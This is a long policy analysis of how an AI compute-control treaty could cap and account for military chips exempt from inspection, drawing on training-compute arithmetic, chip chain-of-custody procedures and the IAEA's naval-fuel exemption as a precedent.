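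Drafters could also limit the speed of connections between chips inside an enclave. With 2025 methods, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could therefore confine a data center to running models. This would suit armed forces that mostly run models bought from companies, provided they let inspectors see the wiring.

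### Equal or proportional caps

The Diffusion Rule used both fixed and proportional caps. Its basic national ceiling was the same for every country it covered, regardless of the size of the economy. The Bureau of Industry and Security set proportional limits for approved companies from the United States and the 18 exempt countries. Each could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. A US company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

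A proportional cap would appeal to states with large AI industries, but it would grow with those industries. Under a 2 percent cap, a state with a million H100-equivalents could exclude 20,000. If its stock grew to five million, it could exclude 100,000, even though a forbidden model would need no more compute than before. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, and the same applies to excluded chips. Inspectors would also have to verify a state's entire stock before calculating its limit.

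An equal cap is easier to verify, but a country with a small army would receive the same allowance as the United States or China. Allies could also combine their allowances. If ten of them connected their enclaves for one training run, they would have ten times the compute the drafters intended any one state to exclude.

### Lowering the cap over time

The company allowances in the Diffusion Rule rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027 because the bureau wanted them to stay about 12 months behind the growing clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. A treaty that aims to keep AI below a fixed level of capability would need a falling cap, because the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap of 9,000 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 3,000 after one year and 1,000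 after two to have the same effect. The same progress would let armed forces do more with each chip, so their loss would be smaller than the drop in the cap.

The procedure for lowering the cap could matter as much as the rate. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it by consensus. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction. Under an automatic schedule of reductions, a state that opposed one would have to persuade the others to stop it.

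Lowering the cap brings little benefit once it is far below what a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them. If inspectors might be missing 10,000, cutting the declared allowance from 1,000 to 500 would reduce the possible uninspected total by less than 5 percent.

### An example clause

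The clause below combines these choices. The numbers are placeholders, and 15,824,000 TPP equals 1,000 H100-equivalents.

> 1. A state may keep AI chips outside routine inspection only in enclaves. It may have no more than three enclaves and must declare their locations.
> 2. The chips in all of a state's enclaves together may never exceed 15,824,000 TPP or 80,000 gigabytes of memory. Every chip in an enclave counts, whoever owns it and whether or not it works.
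> 3. These chips together may run for no more than 4 million H100-equivalent hours in any 365-day period.
> 4. Chips in an enclave may not share a training run with chips anywhere else, however they exchange data.
> 5. The limits in paragraphs 2 and 3 fall by one quarter every January 1 unless all parties agree otherwise.
> 6. Every limit on training in this agreement also applies inside enclaves.

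| Words in the clause | What a state could do without them |
|---|---|
| "only in enclaves" | Call any building a defense site and close it to inspectors |
| "no more than three" | Scatter its chips over too many sites to monitor |
| "At no time" | Move chips out before a reporting date and back afterward |
| "all its enclaves together" | Use a full allowance at every site |
| "TPP" | Replace its chips with faster ones |
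| "80,000 gigabytes" | Collect slow chips with enough memory for very large models |
| "whoever owns it" | Leave out chips that belong to contractors |
| "whether or not it works" | Report chips as broken and repair them later |
| "In any 365 days" | Use one year's hours in December and the next year's in January |
| "4 million H100-equivalent hours" | Run the full stock all year, for 8.76 million hours |
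| "anywhere else" | Combine its enclaves or borrow an ally's |
| "however they exchange data" | Stay just below a limit on cable speed, or carry data on drives |
| "unless all parties agree otherwise" | Veto each reduction |
| "also applies inside enclaves" | Treat freedom from inspection as permission to train a forbidden model |

Two of these loopholes resemble provisions of the Diffusion Rule. The bureau measured compliance with the 50 percent limit on US companies on only two reporting dates a year, and it stopped counting chips once they were lost or damaged or had failed. The MIRI draft avoids the problem with broken chips by counting them until the technical body certifies their destruction.

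Paragraph 6 would be the hardest to enforce. A thousand H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, using less than a fifth of the hours that paragraph 3 allows. Under a threshold as low as MIRI's, the parties would need much smaller numbers in paragraphs 2 and 3, or some way to check what the chips inside an enclave are doing.

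## What excluded compute alone could train

The total FLOP of a training run is the product of four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait, about 10^15 for an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of every run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 50 percent utilization, one H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10^22 a year. Sixteen of them would need 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, about four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Larger stocks get there much sooner:

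| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 100 | 230 days | 6.3 years | 63 years | 630 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days | 6.3 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days | 230 days |

These columns span the training thresholds in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. At 40 percent utilization, every training time would be a quarter longer. An H100 training with 8-bit numbers would take about half the time.

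Newer chips may gain more from 8-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the gain at 4.4 times for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If a treaty converted Rubin chips into H100-equivalents by their 16-bit speed, a state that filled its cap with them could do 2.2 times as much 8-bit training as one that filled it with H100s. Drafters could prevent this by converting each chip using whichever number format gives it the highest rating.

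The formula can also give the largest cap that meets a chosen minimum training time. If negotiators want excluded chips, working alone, to need at least a year to reach the threshold, the cap can be no higher than about 63 chips for a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, 630 for 10^25 and 6,300 for 10^26. The right minimum time depends on how long the other parties would need to notice a violation and respond.

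A real project would probably take longer than the table suggests, because chips fail and first attempts go wrong. But a state could not count on a rival's enclave becoming obsolete. IFP, a Washington think tank, found that developers have trained leading models on each generation of chips for roughly four years.

### Comparison with commercial and military clusters

On December 4, 2026, the US company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, backslashN notes. AI companies usually keep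 such numbers secret.

An enclave with 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore match the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models in less than eight months. It would also need the company's methods and data, which are harder to obtain than chips.

The disclosure allows for exceptions among the most capable models. Nesov, inferring as an outsider, guesses that training Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips almost two years. He also guesses that methods from later in 2026 could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP.

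If they are roughly right, a treaty meant to forbid models like those of 2026 would need a threshold below 10^26. For domestic regulation, Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, but it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, IT之家 reports. At a threshold of 10^25, 10,000 excluded chips could complete a forbidden run in 23 days.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. A cap of 10,000 chips would be fairly safe if those capabilities require 10^27 FLOP and far too high if they require 10^25, and nobody yet knows which figure is closer.

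Public figures for military AI clusters are scarce, and the available procurement records describe small purchases. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested match the first row of the table. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Even if all 56 chips were as fast as an H100 and ran as one cluster, they would need more than a year to reach 10^24 FLOP.

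These records cover only purchases that investigators happened to find, so they are weak evidence of how much compute the PLA owns. The national total is a better guide to how much it could obtain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two analysts reached that figure independently, one by counting the chip supply and the other by working out what Chinese models would need. A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 0.4 percent of that stock, so the government could fill it easily.

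### How algorithmic progress shrinks a safe cap

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that is safe today has to fall by the same factor:

safe cap after *t* years = safe cap today ÷ *g*^*t*

| Years from now | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 278 |
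| 3 | 370 | 46 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate in the MIRI draft. The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which puts scores from many tests of AI models on a common scale. After three years, the two rates imply caps that differ by a factor of eight.

The example clause above caps the number of chips at 1,000 and cuts the cap by one quarter each year, which would be too slow to keep up with either rate. After three years it would still allow 422 chips, but keeping up with a threefold yearly rate would require a cap of 37.

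Neither rate is a safe basis for a long schedule. Researchers usually have to estimate how much compute a company used before they can calculate how efficient its methods are. If they overestimated the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish suggests, they probably underestimated recent gains in efficiency.

The pace can also change. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That growth comes from more compute and data as well as better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size.

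Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic innovations than the headline rates imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but a lot in large ones. His example, with invented numbers, is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

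The last row of the table should therefore not be taken literally, since a single chip in 2031 is unlikely to match 10,000 of today's. The early rows are more believable. Several thousand chips can carry out training runs of 10^25 FLOP, which are large enough to benefit from most methods that companies develop for their own models. A sensible schedule would start with steep cuts to the cap, followed by reviews based on new measurements, including tests of what small clusters can train.

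### Compute beyond the final training run

The run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours, which would cost about $110 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so one such run would cost about 1 percent of that quarter's bill. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays for work that a limit on the final run would not cover.

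**Experiments.** Researchers find better methods by trying ideas in smaller runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labor and a tenth of the compute, progress would continue at about 35 percent of its original speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli lowers that share to less than half by accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic had reason to give its researchers, and concludes that the result supports limits on research compute.

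An enclave with too little compute for a forbidden training run could still spend years improving the methods for one. Staff could take the results out of the enclave as a few pages of code. An agreement that aims to slow research as well as forbid large models would have to count small training runs too.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pacing AI development by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Limits based on that measure alone would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds.

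A limit on training FLOP could also miss much of this compute, depending on how the limit defines training. Generating the attempts a model learns from can take a large share of the compute, and on the chips it looks like ordinary use of a finished model. An agreement would have to count those operations as training whenever a developer uses the results to change a model.

**Further training of an existing model.** A state could bring a finished model into an enclave and continue training it there. For this reason, the MIRI draft sets a lower cap on further training, 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100-equivalents could reach in 2.3 days. Without a rule on accumulation, a developer could also split a large run into many small ones, each starting where the last one ended. An agreement should therefore count all the training a model has received, including that of any earlier model it started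 from.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This method, called distillation, transfers some of the stronger model's abilities at far lower cost. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA is already buying models distilled from American ones. Anthropic says distillation and evasion of export controls have helped Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, though the company has a commercial interest in that argument.

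When a model is trained on a stronger model's answers, its compute total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. Adding all of that compute would be unreasonable, because training on even a few answers could then put a small model over the threshold. A more practical rule would limit the bulk output that enclaves may take from models at inspected sites. Inspectors could check compliance at those sites, but they would miss outputs that reached enclaves through private accounts or on a drive.

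**Running many copies.** An enclave could also run a forbidden model that was trained elsewhere or stolen. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations for each active parameter (a number in the model used in the calculation). Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. At that size and 20 percent utilization, 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce about 2.2 million tokens a second, enough to run more than 40,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

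A training threshold has no effect on these copies, whereas a cap on chips limits how many can run at once. If the copies did AI research, they would also add to the labor in Tadepalli's formula.

At an inspected site, operators could record these uses separately. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its chip-hours by type of work, user and model. Auditors would calculate the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. In the paper's invented example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent when a company slows down. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak against a company that wants to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how developers divide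 their compute.

No military would hand over such logs for classified work, so the cautious assumption is that an enclave's entire capacity might go to the use the other parties to the agreement fear most. At 50 percent utilization, 1,000 chips could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the other parties would have to treat all of it as possible training.

### Hidden chips and declared chips

A cap on excluded compute covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of what they would miss. It recommends Plan A, an agreement in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

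Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most AI chips are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would lead investigators to many of the others. Plan A calculates that a state using the 1.5 percent they failed to find would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

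In the comments on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the modelers writes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. The modelers give such a project about a 10 percent chance of secretly building AI at the level of top human experts before 2040. They see about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by then.

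The decade is much longer than the training times above because Plan A models a whole research program, in which a covert team has to discover new methods as well as use known ones. In one branch of the scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than five days.

As a rough check, Tadepalli's formula implies that a team with one-thirtieth of the compute and the same labor would progress at about 22 percent of the original speed, taking 4.6 years to make what was previously one year's progress. If it also had one-thirtieth of the labor, it would need 30 years. A decade is plausible within that range, provided few new methods developed elsewhere reach the covert team.

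That condition is difficult to meet, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research. The governments can forbid developers to use dangerous methods at inspected sites, but a covert team could still read about them. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* argues that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, because Anthropic's disclosure suggests that leading models take less compute to train and that better algorithms are easier to find. The pause in Plan A would then have to be shorter.

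The 98.5 percent estimate may also be too high. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Direct evidence from indictments and press investigations accounts for nearly 300,000. C4ADS traced 50 shipments that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. For these chips, a manufacturer's records may list a buyer in the wrong country. But the smuggling figures reflect only what one government failed to track from abroad. Under an agreement, investigators could also visit data centers and compare records with Chinese officials.

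If China hid 1.5 percent of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, it would have 42,000 uninspected chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 55 days. Openly excluding another 1,000 chips from inspection would increase the number of uninspected chips by only 2.4 percent, while excluding another 42,000 would double it.

Declared chips are easier to watch than covert ones because other governments know where they are. They are also easier for the host to use, because an enclave can obtain electricity, staff and spare parts openly, while a covert project has to conceal all three.

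An enclave could hide a covert project. From a satellite, a building with 1,000 chips may look much like one with 5,000, and the site's guards, cooling equipment and large power line would not raise suspicion. The estimate of hidden chips therefore depends partly on the cap on declared ones, because a generous exclusion with weak checks would make it easier to hide more chips.

### Breakout time when a state takes back inspected chips

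A state that decided to break an agreement could expel the inspectors and seize its own inspected chips. Its breakout time would then be roughly

preparation time + remaining FLOP ÷ (excluded and seized chips × peak speed × utilization)

Suppose a state has 10,000 excluded H100-equivalents and seizes another 100,000. If it started a training run after the seizure, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in 21 days using all of them. If it had secretly started the run on the excluded chips 200 days before the seizure, it would already have completed 86 percent of the work and could finish in less than three days. With a cap of 1,000 excluded chips, the same secret start would complete less than 9 percent, and the rest would still take about 21 days after the seizure.

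In this example, the lower cap gives the other parties 18 more days of warning. This benefit shrinks as the inspected stock grows. If the state could seize a million chips and use them efficiently in one run, the run would take only about two days, even with the lower cap.

Preparation could add to these times. Engineers would have to disable monitoring equipment, connect the clusters and adapt the software to more chips. An enclave would let them rehearse much of this work in secret, so excluded compute can shorten a breakout even when it adds almost nothing to total computing speed.

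*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, applies the same concern to Plan A. The plan holds back software progress from about 2030 but lets inspected compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year could take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

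Plan A would put almost all US data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. Forethought doubts that these measures would work quickly enough. Detection might take days, and a state might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism or might copy its models to another site before an attack.

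Plan A also lets countries keep some chips in "cold storage", where the other side cannot destroy them. These chips resemble excluded compute because they would survive the end of the agreement. Forethought's account has the United States holding 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent by 2040, but 80 and 8 percent of the stored chips. If each side destroyed the other's data centers, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. Negotiators setting caps on excluded compute would face the same problem, because the chips a rival cannot reach would matter most if the agreement collapsed.

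## Accounting for chips moved from inspected to excluded inventories

A cap on excluded compute limits a state only if the other parties can tell how many chips have gone into its enclaves. Most of those chips would come from the state's own commercial data centers, which hold thousands of identical ones. A common type of server holds eight H100s, so 1,000 chips fill 125 servers, which a few trucks could move overnight. If nobody records the transfer, an enclave with a declared stock of 1,000 chips could hold 2,000.

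In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend prioritizing tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centers, because secret sites may be hard to find, while few companies make the chips. In the low-tech version of their approach, inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. An exclusion allows chips to leave an inspected data center legally, so inventory records have to include their transfer to the enclave.

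### The balance for one enclave

The basic calculation is the same as for a warehouse:

opening stock + receipts − removals − verified destruction = closing stock

Receipts are chips that enter the enclave during the year. Removals are chips that leave it intact and return to an inspected site. Verified destruction covers chips that inspectors have seen destroyed. The result is the book stock, the number of chips that should be inside. Once somebody counts the chips, a second calculation is possible:

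unexplained difference = book stock − counted stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, does the same subtraction for uranium and plutonium and calls the result "material unaccounted for". At a plant that processes nuclear material in bulk, the result is rarely zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. Chips can be counted one by one and carry serial numbers, so the result for them should be exactly zero. Any other result means a clerical error, a loss or a deception.

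Suppose an enclave under the earlier example clause has a cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which falls to 750 the next January 1. For simplicity, all its chips are H100s.

| Date | Event | Change | Book stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | Opening stock | | 920 |
| March | Chips arrive from an inspected data center | +80 | 1,000 |
| June | Failed chips leave, and inspectors watch their destruction | −24 | 976 |
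| July | Replacements arrive | +24 | 1,000 |
| December | Chips return to an inspected data center | −250 | 750 |

Over the year, 920 + 104 − 250 − 24 = 750. The enclave reaches its cap twice without exceeding it, and the December removals bring it down to the new limit in time.

Suppose a count on December 31 finds 758 chips. The unexplained difference is −8, so eight chips, a server's worth, have entered without a record. If the count finds 742, the difference is +8, so eight chips have left without a record and may be running where nobody monitors them. Inspectors should keep a separate balance for each enclave, because in a national total a surplus at one could cancel out a shortage at another.

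Eight H100s would need about 80 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a discrepancy of eight chips is no danger in itself. To decide when missing nuclear material is serious, the IAEA uses the amount it treats as enough for one bomb, which is 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of separated plutonium (Rauf 2026, *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*). An AI agreement could derive a similar figure from its training threshold. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the figure might be 630 H100s, enough to complete a forbidden run in a year. Inspectors would also have to add up discrepancies over time, since a state that diverted eight chips a month would have 630 in less than seven years.

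Counting the chips inside an enclave requires a restricted visit, and between visits the other parties can rely only on the book stock. They can check inspected sites far more often. Any chip missing from those sites might be in an enclave, so the accounts for the inspected stock have to be very accurate. If China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, an error of 0.1 percent would be 2,800 of them, nearly three times the cap in this example.

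### A transfer step by step

A chain of custody is an unbroken record of where an item has been and who held it. For excluded chips, this record has to begin outside the enclave, because a chip that goes straight from the factory to a military site, or from one ally's enclave to another's, has no earlier inspection record for comparison. Every chip should therefore enter an inspected inventory first, even if the army ordered it.

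The transfer begins with a notice to the treaty's inspection body, perhaps 14 days ahead, as the MIRI draft requires for any movement of chips. The notice lists each chip's model, rated speed, memory, serial number and present location, but not its intended military use, which the inspection body does not need to know. The inspection body adds the shipment to the enclave's recorded stock and refuses the transfer if the total exceeds the cap.

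Inspectors then go to the data center and compare the chips with the list. Printed labels are easy to copy, so an electronic check would be better. Some chips contain a secret key and can use it to sign a random number that the inspector supplies, a simple form of hardware attestation. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted such a key could fake a chip's location. Someone with the key could also make one chip pass for another. Photographs of the circuit boards would provide a second check.

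Next, staff pack the chips in crates, and both sides attach numbered seals that show visible damage if removed. The military may worry that foreign inspectors have tampered with hardware that will soon do secret work. One remedy is for the host to present 120 chips when only 80 will be moved. After the inspectors have finished, the host picks 80 at random and leaves the rest at the data center, so an inspector who wanted to plant a device could not know which chips would be moved.

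The handover takes place in a room at the enclave's boundary. Inspectors examine the seals, watch the host's staff open the crates, and read the serial numbers again. An officer signs for the chips and takes them inside, and the inspectors leave with the empty crates. This procedure covers only announced deliveries, so monitoring at the gate would have to detect unannounced ones.

Finally, both inventories record the transfer under the same reference number. The data center's account shows a debit of 80 chips and the enclave's shows a credit of 80, so the national total stays the same. Until the officer signs, the chips belong to the inspected inventory, so if a crate disappears in transit, the loss appears in the inventory that inspectors have the right to investigate. A debit without a matching credit after a day or two should trigger an inquiry.

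### Failed, repaired, upgraded and returned chips

Chips break down, and armed forces replace old hardware, so an enclave's stock would change even if its size stayed the same.

| Event | Inspected inventory | Enclave inventory | Check at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip fails inside the enclave | No change | No change | None, because the chip still counts |
| A failed chip leaves for destruction | No change | −1 | Identity, then destruction in front of inspectors |
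| A chip leaves for repair | +1 | −1 | Identity |
| The repaired chip goes back | −1 | +1 | The full transfer procedure |
| A new chip replaces an old one | −1 for the new chip, +1 for the old if it still works | −1, then +1 | Identity of both, and the change in speed and memory |
| A chip returns for good | +1 | −1 | Identity, compared with the record of its entry |

Replacements for failed chips are the easiest transfers to abuse, because inspectors outside the enclave cannot tell whether a chip the host state reports as dead has failed. Suppose a state with 1,000 excluded chips reports 90 failures a year, brings in 90 replacements each year and promises to hand over the dead chips later. If the old chips still work and never come out, the enclave has 1,450 working chips after five years. If dead chips must leave before replacements enter, the state gains nothing from a false report, because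 it has to give up one chip for every new one.

The order also matters to an honest state. In the example year, the enclave was at its cap when 24 chips failed. If the replacements had arrived before the failed chips were removed, the enclave would have held 1,024 chips and broken the agreement during ordinary maintenance. Removing the failed chips first leaves the enclave short of capacity for a brief period. The host could shorten that period by keeping sealed spares in the boundary room, still on the inspected inventory, and exchanging chips there the same day.

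A military may refuse to give foreigners a chip that has processed secrets. The processor's working memory loses its contents without power, but small storage parts on the circuit board may keep some data. The host could remove and crush those parts before the handover, provided the processor remains identifiable. If the host crushed everything inside the enclave and handed over only fragments, they might come from a different chip.

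Repairs can also hide a substitution. If a repair shop fits a new processor to an old board, the new processor should go through the transfer procedure, and the old one should stay listed until inspectors see it destroyed. Records of upgrades should include changes in speed and memory, the units of the cap, as well as in the number of chips. When chips return to inspected service, inspectors should look for older hardware with copied labels, because such a swap would let the state keep the better chips in the excluded inventory.

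### What sampling can find

Inspectors cannot examine every chip in a large data center on every visit, but they can learn a lot from a random sample if they can access the sampled chips.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips on its register but has secretly sent 500 of them to an enclave. An inspector draws serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. Each draw has a 95 percent chance of picking a chip that is still there, so the chance that *n* draws all miss the diversion is about

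0.95^*n*

For 59 draws, this is 4.8 percent. By checking about 60 chips, inspectors therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 500 missing. Smaller diversions and larger stocks require bigger samples:

| Chips missing | Checks needed among 10,000 | Checks needed among 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | About 6,000 |
| 100 | About 290 | About 29,500 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 259,000 |

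The sample size needed to detect missing chips depends mainly on the share that is missing. That is awkward for an agreement with a fixed cap, because 500 extra chips in an enclave do the same harm whether they came from a stock of ten thousand or a million. In a country with millions of chips, inspectors would need larger samples, or cameras and seals so that they do not have to recheck most chips.

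The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Inspectors should also visit several sites on the same day, or freeze all chip movements during the check, so that the operator cannot truck chips from one site to the next ahead of them. In an electronic check, a missing chip could respond over a network from inside the enclave, and a machine at the data center could relay its reply. Inspectors should therefore disconnect the server from the network or examine the chip itself.

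Once chips enter the excluded enclave, inspectors can no longer choose which ones to see. If the host picks 60 chips to bring out, inspectors cannot draw reliable conclusions about the rest from them. Even a random sample from the enclave's register could only reveal that declared chips were missing. All 750 registered chips might be in place while 5,000 unregistered chips ran in the next hall. To find those, inspectors would have to search the building or use evidence from outside it, such as its power use.

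Counting chips also doesn't show what they compute. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for how known data centers use their chips, and they have to rule out hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. Even complete records of the chips entering and leaving an enclave would help only with the second task.

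### Submarine fuel under paragraph 14

The nuclear inspection system has had a written procedure for moving material into military use since 1972. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but allows them nuclear-powered submarines. The IAEA uses safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Navies do not want inspectors near their submarine reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives.

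*Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2017) explains the steps for exempting nuclear material from safeguards. The state first tells the IAEA what activity the material is for, makes clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and declares that the material will not go into weapons while it is exempt. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that specifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances the exemption will last. During the exemption, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

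The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Like the chip transfer described above, paragraph 14 includes notice, a reported total and a rule for returns, but it sets no ceiling on how much material a state may withdraw.

The rule about earlier promises would be useful for chips too. If a supplier had sold chips on condition that they stay in civilian use, the buyer could not later move them into an enclave.

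Canada was the first country to test the procedure, in the late 1980s. It planned to send its own uranium to a nuclear-armed state, which would enrich it and return it as reactor fuel. One Canadian option would have removed the uranium from safeguards before it left Canada for enrichment. The IAEA's staff wanted Canada to declare the finished fuel on its inventory and only then withdraw it, to keep the exemption as short as possible. But Canada was also considering a direct deal between the two militaries that would avoid paragraph 14, so the staff agreed to offer early withdrawal as a second choice. Canada then gave up the project. Applied to chips, the staff's preferred approach would keep them on the inspected inventory until they reach the gate.

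Three more countries have since begun the process. Brazil's falls under a different text, Article 13 of an agreement with Argentina, the IAEA and the two countries' joint inspection agency. Brazil and Argentina regard submarine propulsion as peaceful and accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, so Article 13 provides for "special procedures" instead of an exemption. *Propulsión nuclear naval* (IAEA, 2024) reports that Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to start talks. By November 2025 the talks had sped up and the IAEA was regularly checking design information, according to the *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2025). The negotiators have time because the first boat is 13 years late, as Petrov (2026) reports in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*.

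Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its defense partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2026 it was still discussing an arrangement with the IAEA, including the structure of the "material balance area", the unit for which the agency calculates a balance like the one above. *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, also reports that inspectors had taken environmental samples at sites connected with the program. Another statement from the embassy and mission says that under the partners' agreement, no nuclear material can go to Australia until the arrangement is in place.

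As of September 10, 2026, Australia and the agency had still not agreed on the arrangement, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). Britain promised that the finished text would go to the Board for "appropriate action" and accused China of using the issue for political purposes. China complained, in a paper that the IAEA circulated, that AUKUS would transfer large amounts of weapon-grade uranium outside safeguards to a country without nuclear weapons.

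South Korea is at an earlier stage. It formally asked for talks in September 2026 and wants to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

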